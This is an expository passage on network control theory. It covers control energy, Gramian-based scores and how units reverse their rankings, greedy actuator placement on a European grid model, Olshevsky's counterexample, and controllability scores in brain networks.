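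Each mode of a network decays or grows depending on the sign of its eigenvalue's real part. Yan and colleagues worked out what happens over long horizons in each case, and in a supplement they did the same for reaching a state from rest.

| Modes of the network | Energy to return to rest | Energy to reach a state from rest |
|---|---|---|
| All decay | Falls to zero from every state | Levels off above zero for every target |
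| Some decay, some grow | Falls to zero from the easiest state, levels off for the hardest | Falls to zero for the easiest target, levels off for the hardest |
| All grow | Levels off above zero from every state | Falls to zero for every target |

The entries for "all decay" and "all grow" swap places between the columns because growing modes carry the system away from rest, just as decaying modes carry it back. Where the energy falls to zero, it falls exponentially. If a mode neither grows nor decays, the energy can keep falling more slowly, as it does for the frictionless cart.

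In *Energy cost for controlling complex networks*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2018) derived approximate formulas for the energy needed to reach a state from rest with any number of driver nodes. As the deadline lengthens, this energy settles at a level that more drivers lower but don't remove. Even when every node has its own input, reaching the hardest target in a stable symmetric network takes energy of at least twice the decay rate of the fastest mode, which is 2 for dx/dt = −x + u. Driving every node does remove the steep part of the energy curve, so that for short times T, reaching a target in any direction takes energy of about 1/T.

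Equal inputs therefore don't give people with different goals equal capacity to influence a system. In the one-variable system at T = 1, someone returning the system to rest from one unit away needs about a seventh of the energy of someone moving it one unit away from rest, and the ratio between the two energies grows without limit as T increases. In a growing system, the person moving it away from rest needs less energy.

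### Links that come and go

All of this assumes that the network stays the same until the deadline, but many real links are intermittent. For example, two people may talk for a few minutes and then not again until the next week. At any moment there may be no path from the driver to most nodes, so one might expect steering to be harder.

Li, Cornelius and colleagues (2016), in *The fundamental advantages of temporal networks*, found the opposite. They define a temporal network as a sequence of snapshots, each with its own links and duration. Changing links can help in the star-shaped network, where no input to the hub can move the two outer nodes apart. If the links are active at different times, the controller can send a different value through each, and the network becomes controllable.

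They tested the idea on face-to-face conversations among 113 people at a conference, recorded by badges the people wore. They divided the record into snapshots of 1,000 seconds and applied control inputs to a fifth of the people. The changing network became controllable after 71 snapshots, or about 20 hours. When they merged the snapshots into one fixed network, control required 185 snapshots, or more than two days. The changing network still became controllable sooner than the fixed one when they shuffled the order of the conversations or who spoke to whom.

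The differences in energy were far larger. In simulated networks of 20 nodes with two very short snapshots, the changing network needed over 130 orders of magnitude less energy than the fixed one. Several conditions apply:

- Within each snapshot the dynamics are linear, and the same nodes are drivers throughout.
- The fixed network in the comparison is the time-weighted average of the snapshots.
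- The gap is largest when the snapshots are very short, and it disappears once every node is a driver.
- There is no general guarantee. Li and colleagues construct an example in which the fixed network allows control of more directions than the changing one.

The calculation also requires the controller to know the whole sequence of snapshots in advance, because the lowest-energy input at any moment depends on which links will be active later. Few people who steer a social system know that sequence in advance.

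Even when changing links lower the control energy, it can remain very high. Very short snapshots also imply a very short deadline, and the energy needed to steer a fixed network rises sharply as the deadline shrinks, so much of the gap reflects how hard the fixed network is to steer. For a 34-node network built from records of data traffic between radios, the minimum-energy path to a target one unit away was about 10^64 units long with fixed links and 10^35 with changing ones, both far too long to be of practical use.

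The qualitative finding is more credible than the size of the numbers, and it implies that fast controllers have an advantage. A controller who can change the input within a snapshot can exploit the differences between snapshots, but one whose inputs change much more slowly than the links faces something close to the average network.

### Two actors with different horizons

Suppose a machine can change some quantity directly, while a person can change it only through an intermediate variable, just as a force changes a cart's position only through its velocity. If one unit of input means the same for both, moving the quantity by one unit in time T takes a control energy of 1/T for the machine and 12/T^3 for the person.

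| Time allowed | Person's energy | Machine's energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.1 |

The machine is ahead by a factor of 1,200 at the shortest horizon and behind by a factor of about 8 at the longest. They are level at about T = 3.5. Both parties act on the same system with the same inputs throughout, and someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing T. (The reversal requires an intermediate variable that retains what the person puts in. If it decays fast enough, the machine stays ahead at every horizon.)

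Parties facing the same deadline may also have different amounts of time to act. If an event calls for a response within one unit of time, and a person takes half of that to notice and decide, the energy for moving the cart rises eightfold. If they take nine tenths of it, the energy rises a thousandfold. For the chain of four quantities, the same delays multiply the energy by 128 and by ten million. A machine that reacts in a hundredth of a unit needs about 3% more energy for the cart and 7% more for the chain than it would with no delay. Slow reactions therefore raise the energy most where influence has to pass through many steps, as it often does in human institutions.

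W_H and W_A each need a stated horizon, which runs from the moment that party can first act to the deadline. W_H + W_A still describes what the parties can do together if the horizons start at different times, but not if they end at different deadlines, because the two matrices then describe the state at different moments.

For stable systems, analysts often let T go to infinity, which removes the horizon from the formulas. This is harmless when both parties have several decay times before the deadline. In the one-variable system, for example, the energy at T = 3 is already within 0.3% of its final value. When the slower party has fewer decay times than that, the infinite-horizon Gramian overstates its steering capacity because it includes time after the deadline.

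## Two actuator designs and four scores that rank them differently

After fixing the horizon, an engineer still has to choose how to reduce the Gramian to a single number. Control engineers commonly use four scores, which can rank the same two designs in opposite orders.

A water tank's state is its temperature in degrees and its level in metres, both measured from their resting values. For simplicity, neither affects the other and the deadline is one step away, so the Gramian W is B B^T, and an actuator of strength b contributes b² to the diagonal entry for the variable it controls. The heater design has a heater of strength 10 and a pump of strength 0.1, so its Gramian is diag(100, 0.01). The balanced design has a heater and a pump of strength 1 each, so its Gramian is diag(1, 1).

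| Score | Heater design | Balanced design | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of W | 100.01 | 2 | Heater |
| Determinant of W | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Trace of W^-1 (lower is better) | 100.01 | 2 | Balanced |
| Smallest eigenvalue of W | 0.01 | 1 | Balanced |

### What each score answers

The worst-case energy is one over the Gramian's smallest eigenvalue. In the heater design, the hardest target of unit length is a one-metre rise in the level, which takes 100 units of energy. In the balanced design, every target of unit length takes 1 unit.

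The trace of W^-1 determines the average energy needed to reach a target x of unit length in a random direction. In n dimensions, each coordinate of x has a mean square of 1/n, so the mean of x^T W^-1 x is the trace of W^-1 divided by n. This mean is about 50 for the heater design and 1 for the balanced one.

The determinant measures how much of the state space one unit of energy can reach. The half-axes of the reachable ellipsoid are the square roots of the eigenvalues, so its volume is proportional to the square root of det W. (*On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* uses the n-th root instead, which is correct only for two states.) One unit of energy moves the tank by 10 degrees or 0.1 metres in the heater design, and by 1 degree or 1 metre in the balanced design, so both ellipses have an area of π.

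The trace of W has less to do with steering. It measures the total response to random input, as Lindmark and Altafini show by replacing the controller with noise. If every input at every step is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance matrix of the final state is exactly W, so the trace is the sum of the variances of all the state variables. Actuator noise would disturb the tank far more in the heater design, and almost all of the disturbance would be in temperature.

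The four scores form one family because each is equivalent to a kind of mean of the eigenvalues. The trace corresponds to the ordinary mean, the determinant to the geometric mean, the trace of the inverse to the harmonic mean, and the last score is the minimum. These four values are 50, 1, 0.02 and 0.01 for the heater design, and all 1 for the balanced design. The scores differ in how much an easy direction can make up for a hard one. The family dates back at least to Müller and Weber (1972), *Analysis and optimization of certain qualities of controllability and observability*, which Lindmark and Altafini cite for a full account.

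The heater design has both the higher trace of W and the higher average energy, so the two are not inversely related in general, although several papers describe them that way. Pasqualetti and colleagues give a valid lower bound on the average energy, n divided by the trace of W. For the heater design, this bound puts the average energy above 0.02, but the actual value is 50.

Researchers use the trace anyway, partly because it is easy to maximise. The trace for a set of drivers is the sum of the traces for each driver alone, so one can score the nodes separately and take the best. The log determinant is only submodular, so each added actuator helps less as the set grows. In a six-node network from Lindmark and Altafini, nodes 2 and 4 have the highest trace of any two drivers, 6.03, but cannot control the network because node 1 receives no links and needs its own input. Nodes 1 and 4 have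 a trace of 5.65 and a worst-case energy of about 900. Nodes 1 and 3 have a trace of only 3.96, but their worst-case energy is less than 4.

One response is to also report the spread of the eigenvalues, as *Persistent homology broadens the controllable subspace in human structural connectomes* (2026) does for brain networks. One of the paper's measures is the participation ratio, which ranges from 1 when a single direction dominates to n when all directions are equally easy to steer in. The ratio is 1.0002 for the heater design and 2 for the balanced one. Making every actuator a thousand times stronger would not change it, so it describes the shape of the reachable ellipsoid but not its size.

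### Metres and centimetres

Recording the water level in centimetres multiplies the level's entry in W by 100² = 10,000, although the tank itself is unchanged. The Gramians become diag(100, 100) for the heater design and diag(1, 10,000) for the balanced design, which looked balanced only because the level was in metres.

| Score | Heater design | Balanced design | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
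| Trace of W | 200 | 10,001 | Balanced |
| Determinant of W | 10,000 | 10,000 | Tie |
| Trace of W^-1 (lower is better) | 0.02 | 1.0001 | Heater |
| Smallest eigenvalue of W | 100 | 1 | Heater |

Three of the four scores now rank the two designs in the opposite order, because the targets of unit length used to include a rise of one metre and now include a rise of one centimetre, which takes one ten-thousandth of the energy.

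The determinant changes too, but by the same factor for both designs. If the old state is S times the new one, where S is the matrix of conversion factors, the new Gramian is S^-1 W (S^-1)^T, and

log det(new W) = log det W − 2 log |det S|.

The last term doesn't depend on the actuators, so it cancels when comparing two designs. Here, switching from metres to centimetres raises the log determinant from 0 to about 9.2 for both designs, and any difference between them would be the same in either unit. Changing units also doesn't affect the rank of W, which determines whether the system is controllable by Kalman's test, or the energy needed to reach a particular physical state.

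The problem hardly arises when all the state variables are voltages, because they share a natural unit. But an economy's state might include unemployment, prices and public debt, and nothing in economics fixes how many points of unemployment equal one point of inflation. An analyst who ranked human against automated inputs by trace or worst-case energy could reverse the ranking by expressing one variable as a fraction instead of a percentage.

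The difference log det W_H − log det W_A avoids this, but it still depends on the units of the inputs. It also requires both parties to be able to reach every state, since otherwise a determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. It therefore can't be used for the earlier two-node chain, where the machine at node 2 cannot move node 1. Comparing the volumes that each party can reach within its own subspace doesn't help, because one is an area and the other a length, so the result again depends on the units.

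A design can also score high on volume despite a serious weakness. The Gramian diag(1,000,000, 0.00001) has ten times the determinant of the balanced design's Gramian, but moving the second variable by one takes 100,000 units of energy.

### Spreading a budget over the nodes

Recent work uses the volume and the average energy to rank the nodes of a network. Sato (2026), in *Relationship Between Controllability Scoring and Optimal Experimental Design*, analyses what are called controllability scores. Imagine that every node has its own actuator and that all of them share a budget of 1. If node i gets a share p_i, the Gramian is

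W = p_1 W_1 + p_2 W_2 + ... + p_n W_n,

where W_i is the Gramian for node i driven alone at full strength. The volume score is the set of shares that maximises log det W, and the average-energy score is the set that minimises the trace of W^-1. A node's share is its score.

The actuators are hypothetical, and Sato has in mind brains and social networks, where nobody can design a precise input signal but someone still has to decide where to intervene. Driving all the nodes together also avoids the nearly singular Gramians that a single driver tends to produce in a large network. The best shares are unique for almost every horizon, which is necessary for each node to have a definite score.

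Statisticians have worked on the same optimisation problem since the 1950s under the name of optimal experimental design. An experimenter must divide a fixed number of measurements among several experimental conditions. Each condition contributes a matrix of information about the unknown parameters, and the total is a weighted sum like the one for W. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of that sum. An A-optimal design minimises the trace of its inverse, and therefore the average variance of the estimates. Sato shows that the volume score corresponds to D-optimality and the average-energy score to A-optimality. A direction that takes a lot of energy to reach is analogous to a combination of parameters that the data can only estimate imprecisely.

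Statisticians already knew that D-optimal designs don't depend on the units of the parameters and that A-optimal designs generally do. Sato proves the corresponding results for the volume score and the average-energy score, with an example of two nodes that don't interact. Under the average-energy score, the tank's heater and pump each get half the budget when the level is in metres, but the heater gets 99% when the level is in centimetres. Under the volume score, each gets half in both cases.

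The two scores can differ widely even in fixed units. Sato computed both for a directed network of ten nodes. At a horizon of 0.01, every node gets a tenth of the budget under either score. At a horizon of 10,000, node 9 gets 16.7% by volume and 0.23% by average energy. This node receives no links and doesn't decay, so it retains everything its actuator puts in. Over a long horizon, a tiny share is enough to make it easy to move, and a larger share would only lengthen an already long axis of the ellipsoid. That barely lowers the average energy, which depends mainly on the short axes, but doubling the length of any axis doubles the volume. When Sato made node 9 decay at a rate of 1, its share by average energy rose to 19.5%, the largest of any node.

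The volume score doesn't depend on units, but in a network whose links are equally strong in both directions, it gives every node the same share, whatever the pattern of links.

### Naming the outcomes and the targets

Often only a few outcomes matter. Let y = Cx list those outcomes, where C is now a matrix that selects or combines state variables (not Kalman's matrix). The output Gramian C W C^T measures how easily inputs can steer y, just as W does for x. If C only selects target nodes, C W C^T consists of the rows and columns of W that belong to those nodes, as in the earlier discussion of partial control. C can also compute averages or totals, such as the mean opinion in a group.

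The four scores can rank the designs differently when there are two outcomes to trade off against each other, but with a single outcome C W C^T is one number, so they all give the same ranking. If only the temperature matters, that number is 100 for the heater design and 1 for the balanced design. If only the level in metres matters, it is 0.01 for the heater design and 1 for the balanced design. Changing the unit multiplies both designs' numbers by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking.

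Sato (2025), in *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention*, applies the budget method to the output Gramian. This version specifies where inputs can enter separately from the outcomes of interest, which suits most real interventions better than placing an actuator at every node. Narrowing the outcomes can fundamentally change the best allocation. For instance, the volume score gives equal shares in a symmetric network, but the shares may become unequal when only some nodes are targets.

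A designer can also weight each target by how likely it is. *Task-Dependent Weighted Average Energy Controllability Score for Network Intervention* (Sato, 2026) defines z as the gap between the target and the state the system would reach without input. If M is the expected value of z z^T over the targets and starting states, the expected energy is the trace of W^-1 M. M depends only on the means and covariances of those states. If the system starts at rest and all targets of unit length are equally likely, M is the identity matrix divided by n and the formula gives the ordinary average energy.

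Suppose the tank's operator typically wants to change the temperature by about one degree and the level by about one centimetre. In degrees and metres, M is diag(1, 0.0001), and the expected energy is 0.02 for the heater design and 1.0001 for the balanced design. The trace of W^-1 gave the same figures after the switch to centimetres. Anyone who chooses units for an unweighted score is therefore in effect assuming which targets are likely, usually without noticing. If the targets are stated explicitly, the expected energy doesn't depend on the units, because M changes along with W.

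Sato tested the weighted score on the brain networks of 88 people, each divided into 90 regions. The task was to move the network from a state with six rest-related regions active to one with five other regions active. Those five were chosen from the regions that the volume score had ranked highly. Across regions, the weighted score had an average correlation of −0.25 with the unweighted average-energy score and 0.55 with the volume score. The five target regions also ranked in the top five, which is not very surprising because every region has its own actuator and the task is to activate those five. The experiment is better evidence that the choice of task can overturn a ranking than that these regions are important for controlling the brain.

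### Which score for which task

The score has to come from the task:

- Worst-case energy fits a controller who must be able to reach any state, for example to recover from a disturbance that nobody can predict. It requires units in which equal distances matter equally.
- Average energy fits repeated steering towards many different targets. Unless all directions really are equally likely, the weighted version is better.
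- Volume fits a comparison of overall reach when the units are arbitrary and nobody can say which targets are likely, provided that both designs can reach every state.
- The trace of W fits questions about exposure to noise or to uncoordinated inputs. It is a poor guide to deliberate steering.

To compare people with machines, it makes sense to start with the outcomes people care about and calculate C W_H C^T and C W_A C^T for those outcomes. If people's goals are reasonably well known, the expected energy of reaching them is the natural score. But human control is wanted partly so that people can correct problems nobody has foreseen, and for that the worst case over the same outcomes is more relevant than any average over today's goals.

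## Placing high-voltage links on the European power grid

Choosing which actuators to install is harder than scoring one design because the number of possible designs grows quickly. Starting in 2013, Tyler Summers, Fabrizio Cortesi and John Lygeros of ETH Zurich studied this problem on a simplified model of the continental European power grid. Most of the grid runs on alternating current. A high-voltage direct-current link connects two points on the grid through a separate line, and rapidly changing the current at its two ends can damp oscillations. They looked for the placement of ten such links that would make the grid easiest to steer.

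The model has 74 buses, which are junctions where power lines meet, each with a generator and a constant load. Each generator is described by its rotor angle and its frequency, so the state has 148 entries. The dynamics come from a standard nonlinear model of how generators speed up and slow down, linearised around a midday operating point. Each link provides three inputs. A new link also changes the matrix A, but Cortesi, Summers and Lygeros (2014), in *Submodularity of Energy Related Controllability Metrics*, found that the different versions of A were within 1% of each other and used one for all links. With the same A for every link, the Gramian for a set of links is the sum of the Gramians for the individual links.

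A link can join any two buses, which gives 2,701 candidates and about 5.6 × 10^27 ways to choose ten of them. A computer that scored a million sets per second would need about 180 trillion years to try them all.

### The greedy method

The greedy method builds the set one link at a time:

1. Score each of the 2,701 links on its own and keep the best one.
2. Score each remaining link in combination with those already kept, and keep the one that raises the score most.
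3. Repeat step 2 until there are ten links.

This takes 26,965 evaluations, which is easy for a computer. But the method never reverses a choice, so it can miss the best set. The possible loss depends on the score. In 1978, Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved a limit on the loss for any score that is monotone, meaning that an extra link never lowers it, and submodular, meaning that the gain from adding a given link never increases as the set grows.

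Let f* be the gain in score, over the starting point, from the best set of k links. Suppose the greedy method has chosen some links, leaving a gap between its gain so far and f*.

1. Adding all k links of the best set to the current set would close the gap, because the score is monotone.
2. Added separately, those k links have gains that sum to at least the gap, because the score is submodular.
3. At least one of them must therefore close 1/k of the gap or more, and the greedy method picks a link that does at least as well.
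4. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k times f*.

For ten links, 0.9^10 is about 0.35, so the greedy method achieves at least 65% of the best possible gain. As k grows, the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 63% for every such score unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

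### Diminishing returns in the log determinant

Suppose existing actuators give a two-variable system the Gramian diag(1, 1), whose log determinant is 0. Of three candidate links, P and Q each add 3 to the first diagonal entry, and R adds 3 to the second.

| Links already added | Gain in log det from Q | Gain in log det from R |
|---|---|---|
| None | log 4 = 1.39 | log 4 = 1.39 |
| P | log (7/4) = 0.56 | log 4 = 1.39 |

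Once P is in place, Q is worth less than half as much as before because it pushes in the same direction as P. R pushes in a different direction, so its value doesn't change. The greedy method would therefore choose R next.

This makes it harder to compare people with machines. If P belongs to a machine and Q to a person, the person's input is worth 1.39 when we count it first and 0.56 when we count it second, and the score gives no basis for choosing the order.

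The trace is additive, so each of these three links adds 3 to it whatever else is in place. For the same reason, the ten grid links with the highest individual traces are the best set of ten by that score. But the trace is the same for P and Q together as for P and R together.

The smallest eigenvalue is not submodular. Adding R to the original system leaves it at 1, since the first direction is still weak, but adding R after P raises it from 1 to 4. R increases the eigenvalue more when P is already in the set, so the greedy guarantee doesn't apply.

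The rank of the Gramian is submodular, because a new actuator contributes only the directions that the others don't already cover. The log determinant is submodular for every linear system, as *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* proves. The gain from an actuator with Gramian W_a is log det(W + W_a) − log det W. As other actuators add a matrix D to W, this gain changes at the rate

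tr[((W + W_a)^-1 − W^-1) D].

A larger Gramian has a smaller inverse, so the difference in the inner brackets is never positive in any direction. The rate is therefore never positive, and the gain cannot increase.

### What the two scores chose

When links are ranked by the trace of the Gramian, the best few are long lines that cross the grid from northeast to southwest and from northwest to southeast. The next group is clustered in the southeast, where the existing network is sparse. Summers and Lygeros (2013), in *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Placement in Complex Dynamical Networks*, saw this clustering as a possible weakness of the trace, since ranking by it may concentrate actuators on a few directions and neglect the rest. The placement also depended on which outcomes they counted. The best ten links were more evenly spread when they counted only the frequencies, not the rotor angles.

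The greedy method with the log determinant gave a quite different set of links. They were generally longer and more evenly spread, and no bus had more than one. Both sets included links that act strongly on the grid's lightly damped modes, the oscillations that take longest to die away.

Cortesi and colleagues chose the links in two stages because the log determinant is minus infinity for any set of links that can't control the whole grid, which leaves no finite starting point from which to measure a gain. They first chose links to raise the rank until the grid was controllable, then switched to the log determinant. For the second stage, the 63% guarantee compares the greedy choice with the best way of adding the same number of links to those already in place, rather than comparing all ten links with the best ten.

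The 63 per cent guarantee is for the logarithm of the reachable volume, so the guaranteed share of the volume itself can be much smaller. If the best choice of links would multiply the volume by a million, the guaranteed factor is only about 6,000.

Smaller experiments suggest that the greedy method usually does much better than its guarantee. In a random system with 25 possible drivers, Cortesi and colleagues checked all 480,700 ways to choose seven. The greedy set reached 98% of the best log-determinant score and beat 99.93% of the alternatives, but its reachable volume was only 68% of the best. In 500 further random systems, the greedy set always beat at least 99.5% of the alternatives. But these systems were random and small, and nobody can run the same check on the grid.

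The guarantee applies to a score computed from a linear model, and it would hold even if the model described the grid badly. One reason to install such links is to keep generators in step after a disturbance, but a serious fault can push the grid far from the operating point where the linear equations hold. A model based on a midday snapshot may also be less accurate at night, when demand and generation are different. The Gramian puts no limit on the current in each link. The study stresses that it leaves out cost, geography and politics, and it is meant to illustrate the method rather than serve as a building plan.

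### A proof that failed

*On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* also claimed, as did Cortesi and colleagues, that the negative trace of W^-1 is submodular. This would have extended the 63% guarantee to average energy. It also sounds plausible that each new actuator should save less energy than the last.

Olshevsky (2016), in *On (Non)Supermodularity of Average Control Energy*, showed that the claim is false. The attempted proof follows the one for the log determinant, but the rate of change now contains squares:

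tr[((W + W_a)^-2 − W^-2) D].

For this to be negative or zero in every case, squaring would have to preserve the order of matrices. It does for positive numbers, but not for matrices. Call U smaller than V if x^T U x ≤ x^T V x for every x. Olshevsky gives the example

U = [10, 6; 6, 10] and V = diag(80, 11),

where a semicolon separates the rows. U is smaller than V. But the bottom-right entry of U² is 136 and that of V² is 121, so U² is not smaller than V². The off-diagonal sixes are responsible, because squaring U mixes them into the diagonal.

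From this mistake he worked backwards to a system where the claim fails. It has two variables that decay independently at a rate of 1/2, so with unlimited time, an actuator with input column b adds exactly b b^T to the Gramian. There are five actuators:

- The first two together contribute diag(256, 1536).
- The third and fourth together contribute [2560, −1536; −1536, 1024].
- The fifth has the column (1, 64) and contributes [1, 64; 64, 4096].

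His numbers show how much the fifth actuator helps in two different sets. The table gives the trace of W^-1 in thousandths, and lower values are better.

| Actuators already in place | Without the fifth | With the fifth | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two | 4.56 | 4.08 | 0.48 |
| First four | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The fifth actuator saves more energy when added to the first four than when added to only the first two. With only the first two in place, the first variable is harder to move, and the fifth actuator has little effect on it. The third and fourth actuators mostly push the two variables in opposite directions, so once they are added, the hardest task is to raise both variables together. The fifth actuator helps considerably with that task.

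In this system some single actuators can't control both variables, but adding a tiny coupling between the variables lets them do so without removing the counterexample. Olshevsky also built a stable six-variable version with symmetric links, in which each actuator drives exactly one variable, and it refutes a similar claim by Tzoumas and colleagues. Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros published a correction to their paper. Their results for the trace, rank and log determinant still stand, as do both grid placements, neither of which used the trace of W^-1.

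The counterexample means that automated inputs can make a human input more valuable as well as less. Suppose a person controls the fifth actuator and a machine controls the third and fourth. If the two cooperate, adding the machine's actuators raises the saving from the person's actuator by about an eighth.

### Weaker guarantees

The greedy method can still be useful for average energy, even though average energy isn't submodular. Summers and Kamgarpour (2017), in *Performance guarantees for greedy maximization of non-submodular controllability metrics*, looked for a guarantee that weakens gradually as a score departs from submodularity, and their guarantee depends on two numbers.

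The submodularity ratio γ is the largest number for which the gains from adding actuators separately always sum to at least γ times the gain from adding them together. It equals 1 for a submodular score. In Olshevsky's example, adding the third, fourth and fifth actuators separately to the first two gives reductions in the trace of W^-1 that sum to 0.00392, while adding all three together reduces it by 0.00399. The ratio for that system is therefore at most 0.98, a mild violation of submodularity.

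The curvature α measures how much of an actuator's gain can disappear as others join it, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The greedy method then achieves at least

(1 − e^(−αγ))/α

of the best possible gain. If α and γ are both 1, this is the familiar 63%.

Calculating γ and α exactly is as impractical as trying every set, so Summers and Kamgarpour derived bounds on them. For average energy, they assume that existing actuators already control the system. Let q be the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian after adding any one candidate, divided by the largest eigenvalue with every candidate installed. Their lower bound on γ is at most q². If q is 1/100, that bound guarantees no more than about 0.01% of the best gain, and q is often far smaller in large networks. For worst-case energy, the bound is zero unless every candidate can control the whole network by itself, which they call an unreasonable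 requirement for large sparse networks.

Their experiments were more encouraging. In networks of 50 nodes, they compared 5,000 random pairs of actuator sets for each of three network types and never found a violation of submodularity for average energy. The measured curvature averaged about 0.01, and they note that a curvature of 0.01 would guarantee 99.5% of the best gain. But curvature is defined by the worst case, and the highest sampled values ranged from 0.66 to 0.99 across the network types. A curvature of 0.99 lowers the guarantee back to about 63%, even if γ is 1. Random sampling can also easily miss the rare sets that violate submodularity.

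A more direct test used networks of 16 nodes with four drivers, which are small enough to find the true optimum. Over 500 networks of each type, the greedy method averaged more than 90% of the best value for both average and worst-case energy. The method therefore seems reasonable for these scores, but the evidence for it comes mainly from small networks.

Another option is to start with every actuator in place and repeatedly remove the one that matters least. *Actuator Placement under Structural Controllability using Forward and Reverse Greedy Algorithms* (2019) proves that, for its score, this reverse method has a ratio above 0 and a curvature below 1. This provides some guarantee, although the ratio may still be very small.

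The theory for rank alone is more complete. Olshevsky had shown earlier that if the smallest set of drivers that makes a network controllable has m members, a fast algorithm can find a set with at most a constant times m log n. No polynomial-time algorithm can do substantially better unless P = NP. He left open the corresponding limit for average energy. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026), a survey, still lists as open the related question of whether a universal constant bounds the submodularity ratio from below or the ratio depends on the system. It also reports that more recent work has extended placement problems to actuators that may fail and to networks whose links change over time.

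### Drivers at cluster boundaries

Submodularity limits how far the greedy method can fall short of a score's best value, but a different method may still give better control. Pasqualetti and colleagues compared three ways of choosing drivers on the earlier models of a 118-bus power system, opinions in an 86-node social network and an epidemic on a 105-node network. They judged each choice by worst-case energy and varied the number of drivers from one to all the nodes.

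The first method chose drivers at random. The second maximised the trace, which in a symmetric network only requires calculating one diagonal entry of a matrix for each node and taking the nodes with the largest entries. The third was their own:

1. Find the cluster of nodes that takes the most energy to control. At the start, the whole network is one cluster.
2. Split it in two with a standard partitioning method that tries to cut few or weak links.
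3. Make the nodes on either side of the cut drivers.
4. Repeat until there are enough drivers.

Drivers at the boundaries can cancel one cluster's influence on another. The controller can then steer each cluster almost as if it were isolated, and the control energy depends on the clusters and the strength of the links between them rather than on the size of the whole network.

The boundary method did better than both alternatives on all three networks, most clearly when there were many drivers. Maximising the trace often chose drivers poorly for worst-case energy. In the ring from their earlier example, it did no better than choosing at random, because every node contributes the same amount to the trace. Putting the drivers in adjacent pairs, one on each side of every boundary between groups of four nodes, was optimal in the small rings they checked.

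The comparison isn't entirely even, since the boundary method looks for the clusters with the highest worst-case energy and the trace doesn't measure that quantity. The social and epidemic models also used random strengths or rates, so the results provide little evidence about any particular community or outbreak. And Pasqualetti and colleagues didn't test greedy selection by log determinant, which had spread the links across the European grid while the trace had clustered them. Their results are good evidence against using the trace to choose drivers for worst-case control, but they don't show whether cluster boundaries would beat a greedy method with a better score.

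## Brain networks, where controllability scores have been most used and most disputed

Many neuroscientists use scores based on the Gramian, and some of the sharpest critics of these scores also work in the field. The work began with *Controllability of structural brain networks* (2015), in which Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues asked which regions of the human brain are best placed to change the activity of the rest.

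They scanned eight healthy adults three times each with diffusion imaging, which maps nerve fibres by measuring how water moves along them. They turned each scan into a linear network in five steps:

1. An atlas divided the brain into 234 regions. Each region is a node, and its level of activity is one entry of the state.
2. Software traced 100,000 paths, called streamlines, through the white matter, the tissue that carries long-distance connections. The number of streamlines between two regions became the weight of their link.
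3. These scans can't show which way signals travel, so every link has the same weight in both directions and the matrix A is symmetric. There are no self-loops.
4. They scaled all the weights to make the network stable.
5. They drove one region at a time and calculated its Gramian for an unlimited time horizon.

Gu and colleagues describe the scaling as division by the mean link weight. That can't be the whole procedure, because stability requires the largest eigenvalue to be below 1, and this division leaves it at least as large as the average number of links per region. *Functional control of electrophysiological network architecture using direct neurostimulation in humans*, a later study of electrical stimulation, ensures stability by dividing by one plus the largest singular value. In a symmetric network, that singular value is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value.

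### Which regions score high

Each region received three scores. Average controllability, the trace of the region's Gramian, is meant to show how well the region can move the brain into many easily reached states. Modal controllability is meant to show how well the region can move the brain into hard-to-reach states. Boundary controllability is high for regions that lie between densely linked communities.

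For each score, Gu and colleagues took the top 30 regions and counted how many belonged to each of eight known brain systems, correcting for system size. The default mode system, which is active when a person is resting, had 30% of the top regions for average controllability. Two systems involved in cognitive control (the frontoparietal and cingulo-opercular systems) had 32% for modal controllability, and two attention systems had 34% for boundary controllability. An even spread would give one system 12.5% and two systems 25%, so the default mode result is striking and the other two are fairly modest.

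The first two scores are reliable. *Controllability Of Brain Networks* (Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, reports that regional values of both scores correlated at about 0.94 between two scans of the same person, compared with about 0.80 between scans of different people. The published paper also reports the same patterns in 85 other adults and in a map of the macaque brain.

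But both scores closely follow a much simpler measure, a region's weighted degree, which is the total weight of its links. Across the 234 regions, weighted degree had a correlation of 0.91 with average controllability and −0.99 with modal controllability. Gu and colleagues interpret the negative correlation as a sign that reaching difficult states requires controlling sparsely connected regions, but a simpler explanation follows from the formulas.

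### Two scores made from the same numbers

In a symmetric network, each mode j shrinks by a factor r_j at every step, where r_j is an eigenvalue of A. The eigenvector entry v_ij describes how strongly region i takes part in that mode. The two scores for region i are

average controllability = sum over j of v_ij² / (1 − r_j²),

modal controllability = sum over j of (1 − r_j²) v_ij².

The first formula follows from the Gramian. A unit pulse into region i excites mode j by v_ij. The squared strength of that mode is multiplied by r_j² at each step, and summing over all steps gives v_ij²/(1 − r_j²). Slowly decaying modes therefore dominate the average score, while the modal score gives most weight to fast-decaying ones.

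For any one region, the squares v_ij² add up to 1 across the modes, so both scores are weighted averages with the same weights. One averages the numbers 1/(1 − r_j²) and the other averages their reciprocals. The average of some positive numbers multiplied by the average of their reciprocals is never less than 1, so

average controllability × modal controllability ≥ 1.

No region can score low on both. If its modal controllability is 0.1, its average controllability is at least 10.

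This inequality still lets a region score high on both, but a second identity ties the scores together more tightly. The sum of r_j² v_ij² over all modes is the i-th diagonal entry of A², which in a symmetric network is the sum of the squared weights of region i's own links. If S_i stands for that sum, then

modal controllability = 1 − S_i,

average controllability = 1 + S_i + the squared effects that take two or more steps.

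Modal controllability therefore depends only on the region's own links. The correlation of −0.99 compares the sum of a region's link weights with the sum of their squares, and these two sums are likely to agree closely. The two scores are also opposed partly by construction, because S_i raises one and lowers the other by the same amount.

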